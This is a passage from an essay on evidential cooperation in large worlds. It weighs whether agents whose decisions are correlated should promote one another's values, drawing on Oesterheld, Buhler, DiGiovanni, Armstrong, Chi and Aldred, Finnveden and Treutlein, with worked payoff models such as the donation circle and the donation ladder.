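In *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had students play a series of prisoner's dilemmas for money, each against a different opponent. In some rounds, the students learned the opponent's choice before making their own. They defected 97% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected and 84% when they knew she had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know her choice.

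On a causal view, a player who would defect whichever way her opponent had chosen has no reason to cooperate just because she doesn't know which it was. We would expect this pattern if some players treat their own choice as evidence about the opponent's, since learning the opponent's choice removes that evidence, much as the postal clerk's tip did. But the pattern doesn't show that they reason this way. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people may act as if they could influence the other player without really believing they can, and that they often fail to think through each possibility when they face several at once.

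Ilan Fischer (2009), in *Friend or Foe*, proposed that people cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma when perceived similarity, the chance they assign to the opponent choosing as they do, exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs. In the dilemma with the psychological twin, where mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each and defecting adds only $1,000, the threshold is 50.05%, which corresponds to a correlation of just 0.001. An EDT agent would follow the same rule if she thought the opponent equally likely to match her whether she cooperated or defected. But the rule takes her estimate of similarity as given, so a player who overestimates it may cooperate with someone whose choice has nothing to do with hers.

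## Whether agents who choose alike also want the same things

An agent may know whose choices are correlated with her own and still have no reason to change what she does. If those agents all want what she wants, she already helps them by promoting her own values. She can gain by promoting other values only if some of the correlated agents hold them.

Even then, the suffering-reducer in Oesterheld's example may not gain by building her society of artists. Her choice is evidence that art-lovers elsewhere are relieving suffering, but also that other suffering-reducers are building societies of artists when they could be relieving suffering. So she needs to know how strongly her choices correlate with those of agents who want other things, compared with those of agents who want the same things.

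### The case for independence

Oesterheld argues that instrumental rationality, which is skill at getting whatever one wants, is independent of what one wants. The formulas for CDT, EDT and FDT fit this view, since each contains a *V* for the value of the outcome and none limits what *V* can be. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes agents who each serve a single cause, such as making paperclips, raising shareholder value or awaiting the Messiah. The same decision theory covers all three, so an agent could switch causes without changing how she gets from her goal to a choice.

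Agents can cooperate without accepting the same decision theory. EDT and FDT both recommend giving in the donation game, but for different reasons, so cooperators are more likely to be a varied group. The theories' agreement is weaker evidence that cooperators are correlated with one another, since an EDT agent and an FDT agent may both cooperate without sharing much of their reasoning.

People who share a decision theory still differ in their values. Two people can agree that one should cooperate with a twin but disagree about whether preventing misery matters more than creating happiness.

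All of this shows that a decision theory can be combined with any values, but not how often each combination occurs. Any surname can go with any eye colour, but both run in families, so two people with the same rare surname are more likely than strangers to have the same eye colour. Decision procedures and values could be related in the same way. Although *V* can stand for any values in the formula, most of the agents who reason most like her may still share her values.

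### Whether reason leads everyone to one morality

Some philosophers think there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently rational agent would discover and want to act on. If so, agents who reason well enough to find the right decision theory might also end up with the same final values, in which case they would have nothing to trade.

This is a strong claim, and many people who believe in moral truths doubt that knowing them would change what every agent wants. A paperclip-maker might fully understand that cruelty is wrong and keep making paperclips. The agents' values would also have to fully converge by the time the agents choose. If the right decision theory is easier to find than the right morality, many agents will have found only the decision theory, and they can still trade.

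People who accept the same morality might still have different goals. Suppose the true morality requires parents to put their own children first. Two parents with different children would then want different things, even if they agreed on every moral truth. They would still need to trade unless their morality gave everyone the same goals.

An agent who isn't sure whether reason leads to one morality can largely leave the question open. If the agents correlated with her all share her values, a compromise between their values and hers is just her own values, so she loses nothing by aiming for it. The choice between helping others and helping herself matters only if their values still differ from hers.

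### Whether only near copies are correlated

Another worry is that an agent's choices correlate only with those of her near copies, who will mostly share her values. Human reasoning varies in many ways, and an interest in superrationality is only a small part of it. Two people could both be drawn to the idea but otherwise think so differently that one's choice is little evidence of what the other will choose.

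The previous section's rule about reasons supports a reply. The reason for cooperating is roughly that, whatever I want, I can expect more of it if agents who reason as I do help one another. This reason doesn't depend on any particular goal, so it can motivate someone who loves art as easily as someone who wants to reduce suffering. If both decide for that reason, a difference in their values should matter no more than a difference in the font of the letter.

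But this reply works only as far as the shared reason determines the choice. People may also be swayed by their mood, a taste for strange arguments, or whether they trust the person who explained the idea. An agent's near copies are more likely than strangers to share these influences. Her choice could therefore be correlated with those of strangers who have other values, but much more strongly correlated with those of agents who resemble her. Oesterheld's critics think this is actually the case.

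### DiGiovanni's and Buhler's objection

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) that humans and early AI systems have a key reason to doubt that ECL should guide their actions, and that the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. He also sketches a model of decision-making on which agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. When he posted the essay on his blog, some time after writing it, he said he thought it basically held up, though he didn't consider it as important as other topics.

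Jim Buhler makes a similar case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a draft from June 2023. When he later published it, he warned that it overstated his confidence and might not match his current views. He regards DiGiovanni's essay as a better version of the same case. Buhler fully accepts that people should cooperate with correlated agents in principle, but he doubts that this should change what anyone does.

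Buhler's example is Alice, who plans to spend her career preventing suffering on a vast scale. He says she should change her plans only if she has a fair number of correlated agents with other values, can find out what those values are and how common each is, and knows what she could do to promote them. He mainly questions whether she can meet the second requirement. One could try to meet it by assuming that Alice's correlated agents are a fair sample of all superrational cooperators, about whom there are at least some clues. Buhler thinks Oesterheld makes this assumption without stating it.

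He rejects it because of two premises:

- If two agents' decisions are linked, this is most likely because they share an origin, such as similar genes, experiences or architecture.
- An origin that links their decisions probably also has a large influence on what they value.

Suppose Alice learns that her choice is correlated with Alix's. On these premises, the correlation is strong evidence about Alix's values, which are probably closer to Alice's than those of a cooperator picked at random.

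Buhler considers the second premise obvious and focuses on the first. He argues that two agents with compatible decision theories must also process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence for their choices to be linked. Otherwise, they may reach different beliefs about whether they are linked. Human beliefs are unstable, and Alice, for example, might respond differently to the same argument if she heard it in another mood or from a speaker of higher status.

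He then asks the reader to imagine Alice after lunch, playing a prisoner's dilemma against two opponents, Alice before lunch and a superrational cooperator from somewhere in the universe who shares no origin with her. Her choice seems clearly more likely to be linked to her earlier self's than to the stranger's. Buhler compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features, but he thinks this explains far fewer close resemblances.

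A defender could assume only that Alice's correlated agents are a fair sample once she leaves out those who share her values. Buhler replies that there are few ways to come to reason like Alice, and it would be surprising if agents with every set of values were equally likely to do so. He knows of no reliable way to estimate what share of her correlated agents have other values, and he thinks that tracing how each came to reason like her would require simulations that use more resources than she could gain from any trade. He concludes that Alice should keep promoting her own values until someone finds better evidence.

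### How far the objection reaches

The comparison with Alice before lunch is convincing, but it involves only one near copy and one stranger. The first premise is about all the agents whose decisions are linked to hers, so the number of each kind also matters. Suppose the universe contains 1,000 near copies of Alice, each with a 50% chance of deciding on the same grounds as she does, and a billion strangers, each with a one in 100,000 chance. She should expect 500 linked near copies and 10,000 linked strangers. About 95% of the linked agents would be strangers, even though each near copy is 50,000 times as likely to be linked to her as each stranger is. These numbers are invented, and other numbers would favour Buhler. The objection works only if near copies are common enough, or strangers' chances low enough, for near copies to make up most of the linked agents.

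The comparison with animals has a similar weakness. All animals on Earth are related, so common descent is the obvious explanation for a close resemblance. If explorers found something like a fish in another galaxy, they would have to explain the resemblance by convergent evolution or chance. A near copy of Alice in a distant galaxy would not share her ancestors either. The copy would exist only because a history very like Alice's had happened again, which may be much rarer than a different history leading to the same way of reasoning.

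For simplicity, Buhler also treats the link between two decisions as either present or absent. Oesterheld's argument can work with weak correlations if there are enough agents, so a case against perfect links is not enough to refute it. In a footnote, Buhler allows that if Alice had an enormous number of correlated agents, the gains from trade might be fairly large even if only a tiny share of them had other values.

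Buhler claims that these links are fragile. He says that on a day when he felt less ambitious, he might not bother to look for reasons to think he was linked to the other player, and would simply defect. A slightly different version of him might therefore choose differently. But then his choice is also weaker evidence of what his near copies would choose, and they are the agents most likely to share his values. Fragility helps his case only if it weakens the correlation with strangers more than the correlation with near copies, which is plausible but which he doesn't show.

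Another possible reply to Buhler is that how agents reach their beliefs can affect whether their choices are correlated. Suppose Alice and a stranger have reached the same beliefs by quite different routes and now apply the same decision theory to them. Their choices may match without being correlated, because correlation depends on what the stranger would do if Alice chose differently. If she noticed a flaw in the argument for cooperating and defected, a stranger who had never thought along those lines might miss the flaw and cooperate anyway. Their agreement would then be a coincidence, and Alice would be wrong to rely on it.

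A more promising defence is to describe the choice more abstractly. Before looking at any particular opportunity, Alice can ask whether to commit to helping her correlated agents, whatever they value. Agents with very different goals face much the same question, so their answers could be correlated even if their later decisions are not. But when she later has to act on her answer, for example by deciding whether to spend this year's savings on art she doesn't care about, she faces a new choice in circumstances that few others share, and the agents who would decide it as she does may be mostly people like her. The defence therefore works best for an agent who can bind her later self, or who is updateless and keeps to the policy she would have chosen at the start, and ordinary people can't reliably do either.

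Oesterheld's conclusion that an agent gains by helping others requires the causes of its choice to cooperate to be largely separate from the causes of its values. His critics' position requires the same causes to shape both, strongly enough that the agent's choice correlates mainly with the choices of like-minded agents. Conjecture's *Human decision processes are not well factored* gives the critics some independent support. It suggests a model in which a person's values, beliefs and decision theory are entangled and do not exist separately, so changing her beliefs can change her values and vice versa. This is only a proposed model, and it fits humans better than agents whose designers gave them a goal and a decision procedure separately. But for humans, it makes complete independence between values and the choice to cooperate hard to believe. The evidence so far favours a stronger correlation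 with like-minded agents, though nobody has shown how much stronger.

### When identical agents want different things

Buhler's argument assumes that agents with much the same origin will want much the same things. Armstrong shows that even identical agents may want different things. He imagines two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". Like the donation-game players who each care about "my balance", they describe their goals in the same words but want different outcomes.

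Armstrong raises the point while studying the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes without knowing which of several possible copies of herself she is, or which awakening this is. In one variant, a fair coin determines whether there will be one copy of her or two, each in a separate, identical room. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Armstrong sets that dispute aside and asks what she should do. His anthropic decision theory applies the ideas behind updateless decision theory and FDT to such cases, and he finds that the answer depends on how the copies feel about one another.

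Armstrong asks whether a copy who wakes on Monday would give up a chocolate so that a copy who wakes on Tuesday could have three. To make the case symmetrical, suppose each of two copies can make the same sacrifice for the other. Each gets three chocolates if both give up theirs and one if both keep theirs.

| What each copy wants | Do the copies agree on the best outcome? | Would she give if their choices were unrelated? |
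|---|---|---|
| The most chocolate for herself | No | No |
| The most wellbeing for all the copies | Yes | Yes |
| The most wellbeing for everyone | Yes | Yes, unless the chocolate would do more good elsewhere |
| Success for a single cause | Yes | Only if it serves the cause |

Only the selfish copies need a correlation to give them a reason to cooperate, because the others already agree about which outcome is best. The selfish copies face a small prisoner's dilemma, so Alice could have something to trade even if she were correlated only with near copies, as long as she and they were selfish.

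Copies who care about one another can still decide differently, depending on how they add up wellbeing. Suppose each copy in the coin-toss variant may buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and that any two copies make the same choice. If they buy at a price of *x* dollars, one copy loses *x* on heads and two copies gain 1 − *x* each on tails. A copy who wants the largest total gain expects

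½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

and should pay up to about 67 cents. If the copies are the only people and she wants the highest average instead, she expects ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) and should stop at 50 cents. A selfish copy's price depends on what counts as "me". Armstrong distinguishes two versions of selfishness, one psychological and one physical, that lead to different decisions.

Selfish copies can trade only if each can affect what happens to the other. If a selfish copy of Alice in another galaxy wants chocolate in her own room, nothing Alice does here can put it there. Agents can trade across a large universe only if their values differ and they care about what happens far away.

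### Five conditions on the other agents' values

That requirement is one of five that Oesterheld sets for cooperation with distant agents:

1. Their values concern the state of the world. If all an agent wants is never to tell a lie herself, honesty elsewhere gives her nothing. If she wants there to be fewer lies, others can help her.
2. Their values reach as far as the helper's region. Someone who cares only about her own village has no stake in what happens in another galaxy.
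3. The helper can find out what they value, at least roughly.
4. The helper is able to promote it. An agent might care above all about a kind of crystal that can form only in conditions the helper cannot create.
5. Helping leaves gains from trade, so that what each side gives up is worth less to it than what it can expect in return.

An agent with several values may meet these conditions for only some of them. The person who refuses to lie may also want less disease everywhere, and distant agents could cooperate with her on that. The second condition also applies to the helper. If the helper cares only about her own village, she gains nothing when a distant agent promotes her values.

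The fifth condition can fail even between agents who wish each other well. Suppose one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples. Each has a kilogram of steel, enough to make 1,000 of either. If both spend half their steel on the other's goal, they still make 1,000 paperclips and 1,000 staples in total, so neither has gained. If each is worse at making the other's product and gets only 300 from half a kilogram, the totals fall to 800 and both have lost. Cooperation benefits them only if something makes the exchange favourable, such as when one agent can easily provide what the other finds scarce.

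Agents who pass all five tests probably have more in common with one another than agents in general do. They all care about outcomes, including distant ones, and they want things that others can understand and provide. This makes them easier to help, but their similarity may also leave them less to trade. Still, the suffering-reducer and the art-lover could both pass, and they have plenty to trade.

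## When it pays to help another agent's values, and whose

Even with suitable partners, an agent should expect to gain less than she gives up if helping them requires a large sacrifice and her choice is only weak evidence about theirs. For two agents, a single inequality determines whether helping is worthwhile. With many agents, the inequality changes because her choice is also evidence about the agents who share her values.

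### The rule for two agents

Suppose two agents each decide whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper *c* and is worth *B* to the other agent. The other helps with probability *q* if she helps and with probability *r* if she doesn't. Helping then brings her *qB*, while refusing brings her *rB* + *c*, because she keeps what the help would have cost. She should help when

*B* > *c* / (*q* − *r*)

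An agent should help another when the benefit to the other is greater than the cost divided by the strength of correlation between them. Oesterheld, who derives the rule, gives the example of two agents who are each 80% likely to do whatever the other does. The strength is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. Either agent should give up $3 if the other would gain $6, but not if the other would gain $4. With perfect correlation, any benefit above the cost is enough, and at a strength of 0.1, the benefit must be more than ten times the cost.

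As before, only the difference between *q* and *r* matters, not how often the other agent helps in general. *Appendix*, a mathematical note accompanying an essay on one-off prisoner's dilemmas, shows that this holds when the payoffs are additive, meaning that the other's help is worth the same to her whatever she does. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. She should cooperate if the chance that she and the other are deciding on the same grounds is above 1/3. If the lone defector gets 5 instead, defecting gains her 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. She then has to estimate how often an opponent deciding on other grounds would cooperate, and the threshold lies between 1/3 and 1/2 depending on that estimate.

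Agents in distant parts of the universe can't interfere with each other, so Oesterheld thinks it is natural to assume that their payoffs are additive. One exception is an agent who wants the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, to be settled at least once somewhere, and so gains nothing from a second proof.

The rule also applies to the donation game, where giving costs $5 and each of the 19 others can send her $2. If her choice is equally correlated with all of theirs, she should give when $38 times the strength of the correlation is more than $5, which means a strength above about 0.13, the threshold found earlier. If the strengths differ, each player contributes $2 times the strength of that player's correlation with her, so giving pays when the 19 strengths add up to more than 2.5. Three near copies with a strength of 0.9 each are enough, even if the other 16 players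 always keep their money.

Oesterheld stresses this difference from ordinary cooperation. A trader normally has to worry about how many people will take her help and give nothing back. In the donation game, a player's calculation depends only on the players whose choices correlate with her own, no matter how many others benefit without giving.

### Whether vast numbers make up for weak correlation

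The donation game favors cooperation because giving up $5 benefits 19 people. Oesterheld's case for cooperating across the universe relies on far more agents. In one of his examples, a billion agents each become one percentage point more likely to cooperate, but an agent gains only from those who help her.

Suppose each cooperator gives *B* to one agent picked at random from the billion. The 10 million extra gifts are then spread over a billion possible recipients, so she can expect to receive 0.01*B*. She should help only if the benefit is more than 100 times the cost, just as if there were one other agent and the strength were 0.01. The number of agents makes no difference, because a trillion agents would make 1,000 times as many gifts to 1,000 times as many possible recipients.

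The number of agents also cancels out in Oesterheld's own sample calculation, in which *n* perfectly correlated agents each help *k* others at random. If *B* is the benefit of being helped by one agent, each can expect to gain *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *B* = *kB*. The expected gain therefore depends on how many others each agent helps.

The number of cooperators matters when helping a value benefits everyone who holds it. A suffering-reducer gains whenever anyone, however distant, relieves suffering, whether or not they meant to help her in particular. If there are only a few common values, 10 million extra cooperators could do a great deal for hers. She has to weigh that gain against the loss of other suffering-reducers' work as well as her own, because they are likelier to spend their resources on art if she does.

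A simple model shows how the two effects compare. Let *N* agents be split equally among *m* value systems. Each agent can either add *u* to her own values or add *v* to one of the other value systems, chosen at random. Suppose one agent's cooperation raises the chance of cooperation by *a* among the agents who share her values and by *b* among everyone else.

There are *N*(*m* − 1)/*m* agents with other values. Her cooperation makes each of them *b* more likely to cooperate, and a cooperator picks her values with probability 1/(*m* − 1). Multiplying these together with *v* gives her expected gain:

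(*N*/*m*)*bv*

On the other side, she gives up *u* herself. Each of the other *N*/*m* − 1 agents who share her values also becomes *a* more likely to give up *u*. Her expected loss is therefore

*u* + (*N*/*m* − 1)*au*

Write *n* for *N*/*m*, the number of agents who hold each value. Setting the gain above the loss and rearranging, she should help when

*v*/*u* > *a*/*b* + (1 − *a*)/(*nb*)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays constant, so in a very large universe helping is worthwhile when *v*/*u* is greater than *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1, her resources must do more than six times as much for other values as for her own for helping to be worthwhile.

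The table gives the smallest ratio of *v* to *u* at which helping breaks even, first for those strengths and then for strengths 100 times weaker.

| Agents who hold each value | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.006, *b* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 105 |
| 100 | 6.04 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.00 | 6.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

So Oesterheld is right that large numbers of agents can make up for weak correlations, but only up to a point. In the last column, they lower the requirement from 1,000 to 6, and no number of agents can lower it further. Large numbers compensate for correlations that are weak with all agents, but not for a correlation that is weaker with agents who want different things than with agents who want the same things. If *a* is far larger than *b*, as DiGiovanni expects, the agent will rarely find an opportunity good enough.

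Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny chance by a huge number. Oesterheld replies that if the others' decisions are mostly independent, the agent can be almost certain that about 10 million more of them will cooperate, so she isn't gambling on one unlikely event. Similarly, if one ball in a thousand is blue, a box of a million almost certainly contains plenty of blue balls. The reply depends on that independence. Her one percentage point might instead stand for a 1% chance that her reasoning is linked to every stranger's and a 99% chance that it is linked to nobody's, in which case she would most likely get nothing. At least part of her doubt should be of this kind, since a mistake in the argument for correlation with strangers would affect all of them at once.

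### What other models find

In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi and Aldred (2024) work through a similar case with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share the decider's values. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what she values or $3 worth of value split evenly among the values of all million agents. The decider's choice raises the chance that each other agent chooses the same way, by 0.002 if that agent shares her values and by 0.001 if not. Her values gain about $21 if she serves only them and about $30 if she shares. Nearly all of the $21 comes from like-minded agents who make the same choice, while nearly all of the $30 comes from agents with other values who also share.

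This agrees with the formula, since *v*/*u* is 3 and *a*/*b* is 2. If the 0.002 were 0.003, she would do slightly better not to share, since serving her own values would bring in about $31.00 and sharing about $30.60. Multiplying both strengths by ten, however, would make almost no difference to which choice is better. Chi and Aldred note that many people initially expect weak influence over each agent to favour defection, and they think this is a mistake when the population is large.

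She benefits from cooperating only if many agents share her values. Chi and Aldred point out that, in their model, a very small minority would do better to keep everything, because it would get so little from the even division. With their figures, the threshold is about 1,000 agents out of the million. A group that would lose by cooperating has no reason to do it, so larger groups shouldn't count on its help either. The model leaves this out because it assumes that one agent's cooperation makes everyone else's more likely.

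Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* drops the assumption that everyone faces the same choice. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. Each thinks that following a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice expects to gain under a deal if Bob sends more than $2, and Bob expects to gain if he sends less than $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents.

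When one side can adjust how much it sends, some deal benefits both if the product of these four numbers is greater than 1: the strength of Alice's correlation with Bob, the strength of Bob's with Alice, the benefit Alice can provide per unit she gives up, and the benefit Bob can provide per unit he gives up. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

Finnveden then makes Alice a paperclip-maker who can produce paperclips for $6 each or staples for $1 each, and Bob a staple-maker who can produce either for $6 each. If the strength of correlation is 0.1 in each direction, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, and no deal is possible. But if the universe contains huge numbers of agents like each of them, with a correlation strength of 0.2 within each kind, each agent's own loss is negligible compared with the total loss of her kind. Each correlation strength between the kinds therefore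 has to be divided by the strength within a kind. The product becomes (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5, and a deal is possible.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of each kind, because a lopsided deal can compensate the more numerous side. If the two sides are symmetric, the condition reduces to *v*/*u* > *a*/*b*. Finnveden's calculation assumes that both sides agree on how many agents of each kind there are, but they may not. Paperclip-makers might take their own existence as evidence that paperclip-makers are common, while staple-makers reason the same way about themselves.

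Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, derives the same kind of comparison from a more general model. An agent's actions in her own part of the universe are negligible when there are many others. She gains from a compromise if what agents of other types would do for her outweighs what agents of her own type would stop doing for her, with each type weighted by how common she thinks it is.

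Treutlein also considers diminishing returns, where agents must decide how much to help as well as whether to. Take two types of agent with equal resources, and suppose that whatever an agent spends on a type's values produces value for that type equal to the square root of the amount. If each type thinks that half of the other agents belong to the other type, the best deal that treats both types equally has everyone spend half their resources on the other type's values, and each type gains about 41%. If each thinks that only a quarter do, everyone should spend 10% on the other type's values, for a gain of about 5%. If each thinks that one in ten do, the share is about 1% and the gain about 0.6%. The gain shrinks roughly with the square of the fraction that each type believes belongs to the other, though Treutlein finds that it shrinks more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

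A ratio of *a* to *b* works the same way as these beliefs. With square-root returns and a ratio of 6, an agent should spend just under 3% of her resources on other values. The first few dollars spent on those values do more than six times as much good as they would on her own, because nobody in her part of the universe has spent anything on them yet. This advantage shrinks quickly as she spends more.

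### Helping agents who cannot help back

In the two-agent rule, an agent helps the same agent who may help her. Oesterheld separates these roles in a game he calls the donation circle. Six players sit in a ring, and each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2 for herself. They all choose once, without communicating. No player can repay the one who gave to her. Yet if they all reason alike, each can expect $5 if she gives and $2 if she keeps.

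The threshold is a correlation strength of 2/5 between her choice and her predecessor's. Her correlation with her successor, whom she helps, doesn't affect what she receives.

Ordinary cooperation could also arise in the circle if the players met repeatedly and saw what their predecessors had done. Each could give only as long as she received, so a player who kept her $2 would eventually stop receiving money herself. But this would happen only if every other player responded in turn, so the incentive weakens as the circle gets longer. The reason to give that comes from correlation between each player and her predecessor does not weaken with the circle's length.

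The players' choices needn't look alike either. Chi and Aldred describe three agents who know that they make decisions in very similar ways:

| Agent | Gets by doing nothing | Can instead | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | Clap her hands, which gives B $4 | 1/7 |
| B | $1 | Whir her antenna, which gives C $5 | 1/4 |
| C | $2 | Stamp her wheel, which gives A $7 | 2/5 |

A can't learn much about C by asking whether C will clap. But if she describes her choice as one between keeping money and giving it, C faces the same choice. A should then compare the $1 she gets if they both keep with the $7 she gets if they both give. The last column shows what each agent gives up divided by what she could receive, which follows from the two-agent rule.

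Because these thresholds differ, one member who would lose slightly by giving can make the whole circle fail, even though no one relies on being repaid. This problem doesn't show up when the players are identical. Suppose the strength of correlation is 0.3 for everyone. A and B would both gain by giving, but C would give up $2 for an expected $1.50, so she keeps her money. If A works this out, she no longer expects anything from C and keeps her money too. B then has no reason to give to C.

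When agents cooperate because their decisions are correlated, no one has to be repaid, so their help doesn't need to be seen. In ordinary cooperation, people respond only to the help they notice, so it can make sense to advertise one's generosity or even fake it. Oesterheld argues that an agent who cooperates because of correlations gains nothing from this. If she talks at length about helping other values but does little for them, she should expect the agents who reason like her to do the same.

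### The donation ladder

Some agents cannot help the agents who could help them. In Oesterheld's donation ladder, the players form a long line, and each can either give the next person $5 or keep $2. Nobody can give to the first player, and the last has no one to give to. Because giving goes only down the line, repeating the game would not let a player influence anyone who could help her.

The players don't know their positions, so in a line of *n* players, each has a predecessor with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. With perfect correlation, giving is worth 5(*n* − 1)/*n* dollars, which is more than $2 even in a line of two. With a correlation strength of 0.5, giving is worth more than $2 only in a line of at least six.

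One person's life can have this structure. She can do things today that her future self will enjoy, but her future self can't do anything for her in return. If she cared only about her present experiences, she would still have a reason to look after her future self, because doing so is evidence that her past selves looked after her.

The reasoning fails if the players know their positions. Player 1 knows that she has no predecessor, so she keeps her $2. Player 2 realises this, expects nothing from player 1, and keeps hers too. Player 3 can foresee what player 2 will do, so she also keeps hers, and so does every later player. Player 42 has a predecessor in almost the same situation as herself, yet she keeps her $2 because of what the 41 players before her have concluded. Everyone ends up with $2, although all but the first would have had at least $5 if everyone had given.

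Game theorists know this pattern from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. If two players know they will play exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since they will defect in the tenth round regardless of what happens in the ninth, they also defect in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Oesterheld suggests that players far down the line might do better not to think through the whole chain. Player 1 can hardly overlook her position, and player 2 will probably notice player 1's. But player 42 could reason that player 41 is in a similar situation and will probably choose as she does. This may work for people who never think of the chain, but it is poor advice for anyone who already has, because ignoring what she knows about player 1 doesn't make her choice evidence about player 41.

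Updateless agents avoid the unravelling even when they know their numbers. An updateless player asks which policy she would have chosen before learning hers. From that point of view, player 1's gift takes $2 from one possible version of her and brings $5 to another. A policy of giving at every position has an average value of (5*n* − 5)/*n* dollars, while making an exception for player 1 lowers it to (5*n* − 8)/*n*. She therefore gives even if she is first. The only exception worth making is for the last player, whose gift would reach nobody. Because player 1 gives, player 2 has no reason to keep her money, so the unravelling never starts.

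Player 1 still ends up with nothing when she could have had $2. Oesterheld admits that she "wins" by keeping once she knows her place in the line. She is like the agent who pays Omega $100 after the coin has landed tails, and anyone who thinks that agent is foolish will think she is too. The policy also requires enough of the other players to be updateless. If each predecessor is updateless with probability *p*, and players who aren't updateless always keep, then giving is worth about 5*p* dollars in a long line. That is more than the $2 from keeping only if *p* is more than 2/5.

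### Strong and weak civilisations

Oesterheld thinks that differences in power often create ladders. He imagines the leader of an advanced civilisation that discovers a much more primitive one. Her advisers want to destroy it and take its resources. The primitive civilisation can't retaliate, and it could never return a favour. But most civilisations hide, so nobody knows which is the strongest, and the leader may one day be at the mercy of a civilisation that sees hers as primitive. If her decision is sufficiently correlated with that civilisation's, sparing the weaker civilisation is evidence that the stronger one would spare hers.

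The same inequality applies here. She should spare the weaker civilisation if the chance of meeting a stronger one, times the strength of correlation with it, times the value of surviving the encounter, exceeds the value of the resources. Survival is so valuable that even small probabilities could be enough. However, if her civilisation has explored widely and met only weaker ones, she has some reason to think that it is the strongest, and if she acts on that thought, she is reasoning like player 1. Oesterheld points out that hiding helps to preserve cooperation for this reason. If every civilisation displayed its strength, the strongest would know that it had no one to fear and, unless it was updateless, would have no reason to be kind.

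An agent can also be unable to help another because of what the other cares about. Oesterheld's character Luca believes that consciousness can't arise from computation alone, and he cares mainly about conscious experience. He thinks there are other universes that a computer could simulate perfectly, and that their inhabitants reason much as he does without being conscious. Nothing that happens there matters to him, so they can't help him. They may still care about what happens in his universe, where he has found easy ways to promote their values. Oesterheld concludes that Luca should do so, because this makes it more likely that agents elsewhere, including some he can't help, will promote his values.

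Oesterheld gives a similar answer about agents who know too little to help. People in a universe with very simple laws might see no reason to believe in other universes, and so cooperate only with their neighbours. People in a universe with more complicated laws, who do believe in other universes, should still help them. The people in the complicated universe have probably never thought of some value systems either, and would want agents with those values to help them anyway. This case is weaker than Luca's because, by the rule about reasons, a decision to help agents in other universes is evidence only about agents who have considered doing that, and the people in the simple universe have not.

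### Whom an agent may leave out

Even if an agent should help those who can do nothing for her, Oesterheld allows her to exclude agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all. This seems to cover animals and infants, which follow no decision procedure of the relevant kind. Anyone who cooperates superrationally knows that this exclusion will never apply to her, so she can welcome the news that agents who reason like her have adopted it too.

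Excluding agents who are not correlated with the decider in this way can matter a great deal when each gift reaches only one agent. Oesterheld supposes that perhaps 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated, and says that accidentally benefiting many of them does no harm. That is true when a gift reaches everyone, as in the donation game. But if each cooperator can help only one agent, and picks at random from the whole population, only one gift in 10,000 goes to a fellow cooperator. If the cooperators gave only to one another, each would receive 10,000 times as much on average.

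Oesterheld thinks any narrower rule is risky. Suppose a player in the donation circle decides to help only those who can help her back. Her successor can't, so she keeps her $2. Her predecessor reasons the same way and gives her nothing. All six players end up with $2 each instead of $5. Even looking for a rule that favours her is bad news, because it suggests that other cooperators are looking for rules that favour them. Dennis's exemption had the same problem.

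Correlation comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between agents who cooperate superrationally and those who don't. When two agents can help only each other, an agent gains more by helping someone whose choice is strongly correlated with hers. Oesterheld says more research is needed to find out whether this holds in more complicated networks. The donation circle suggests that it doesn't hold in general, since a player there gains nothing from being strongly correlated with her successor. Oesterheld also wonders whether cooperators would split into clusters of closely correlated agents. If the most closely correlated agents mostly share the same values, the members of each cluster would have little to trade with each other and would have cut themselves off from the agents who had something to offer.

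Finnveden describes a game in which a narrower rule does seem profitable. We can call the three players Ida, Jon and Kim. Ida has a button that takes $1 each from herself and Kim and gives Jon $3. Jon has a button that takes $1 each from himself and Kim and gives Ida $3. Kim's button takes $1 from Kim and gives Ida and Jon $1 each. The players can also send one another money.

If only Ida and Jon press, they gain $2 each and Kim loses $2. If all three press, the group gains $3 in total. That is less than the $4 Ida and Jon gain without Kim, so no division of the $3 can give them as much and also leave Kim no worse off than if nobody had pressed. Ida can therefore reason that she should cooperate with Jon and ignore Kim, and she should expect Jon to reach the same conclusion. Dennis's exemption failed because he would suffer when others copied it, but Ida gains when Jon copies hers. Finnveden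 thinks that they would probably leave Kim out. Treutlein likewise finds that when one pair's cooperation harms a third agent, there may be no compromise that every subgroup would prefer to keep, if those left out go on pursuing their own values.

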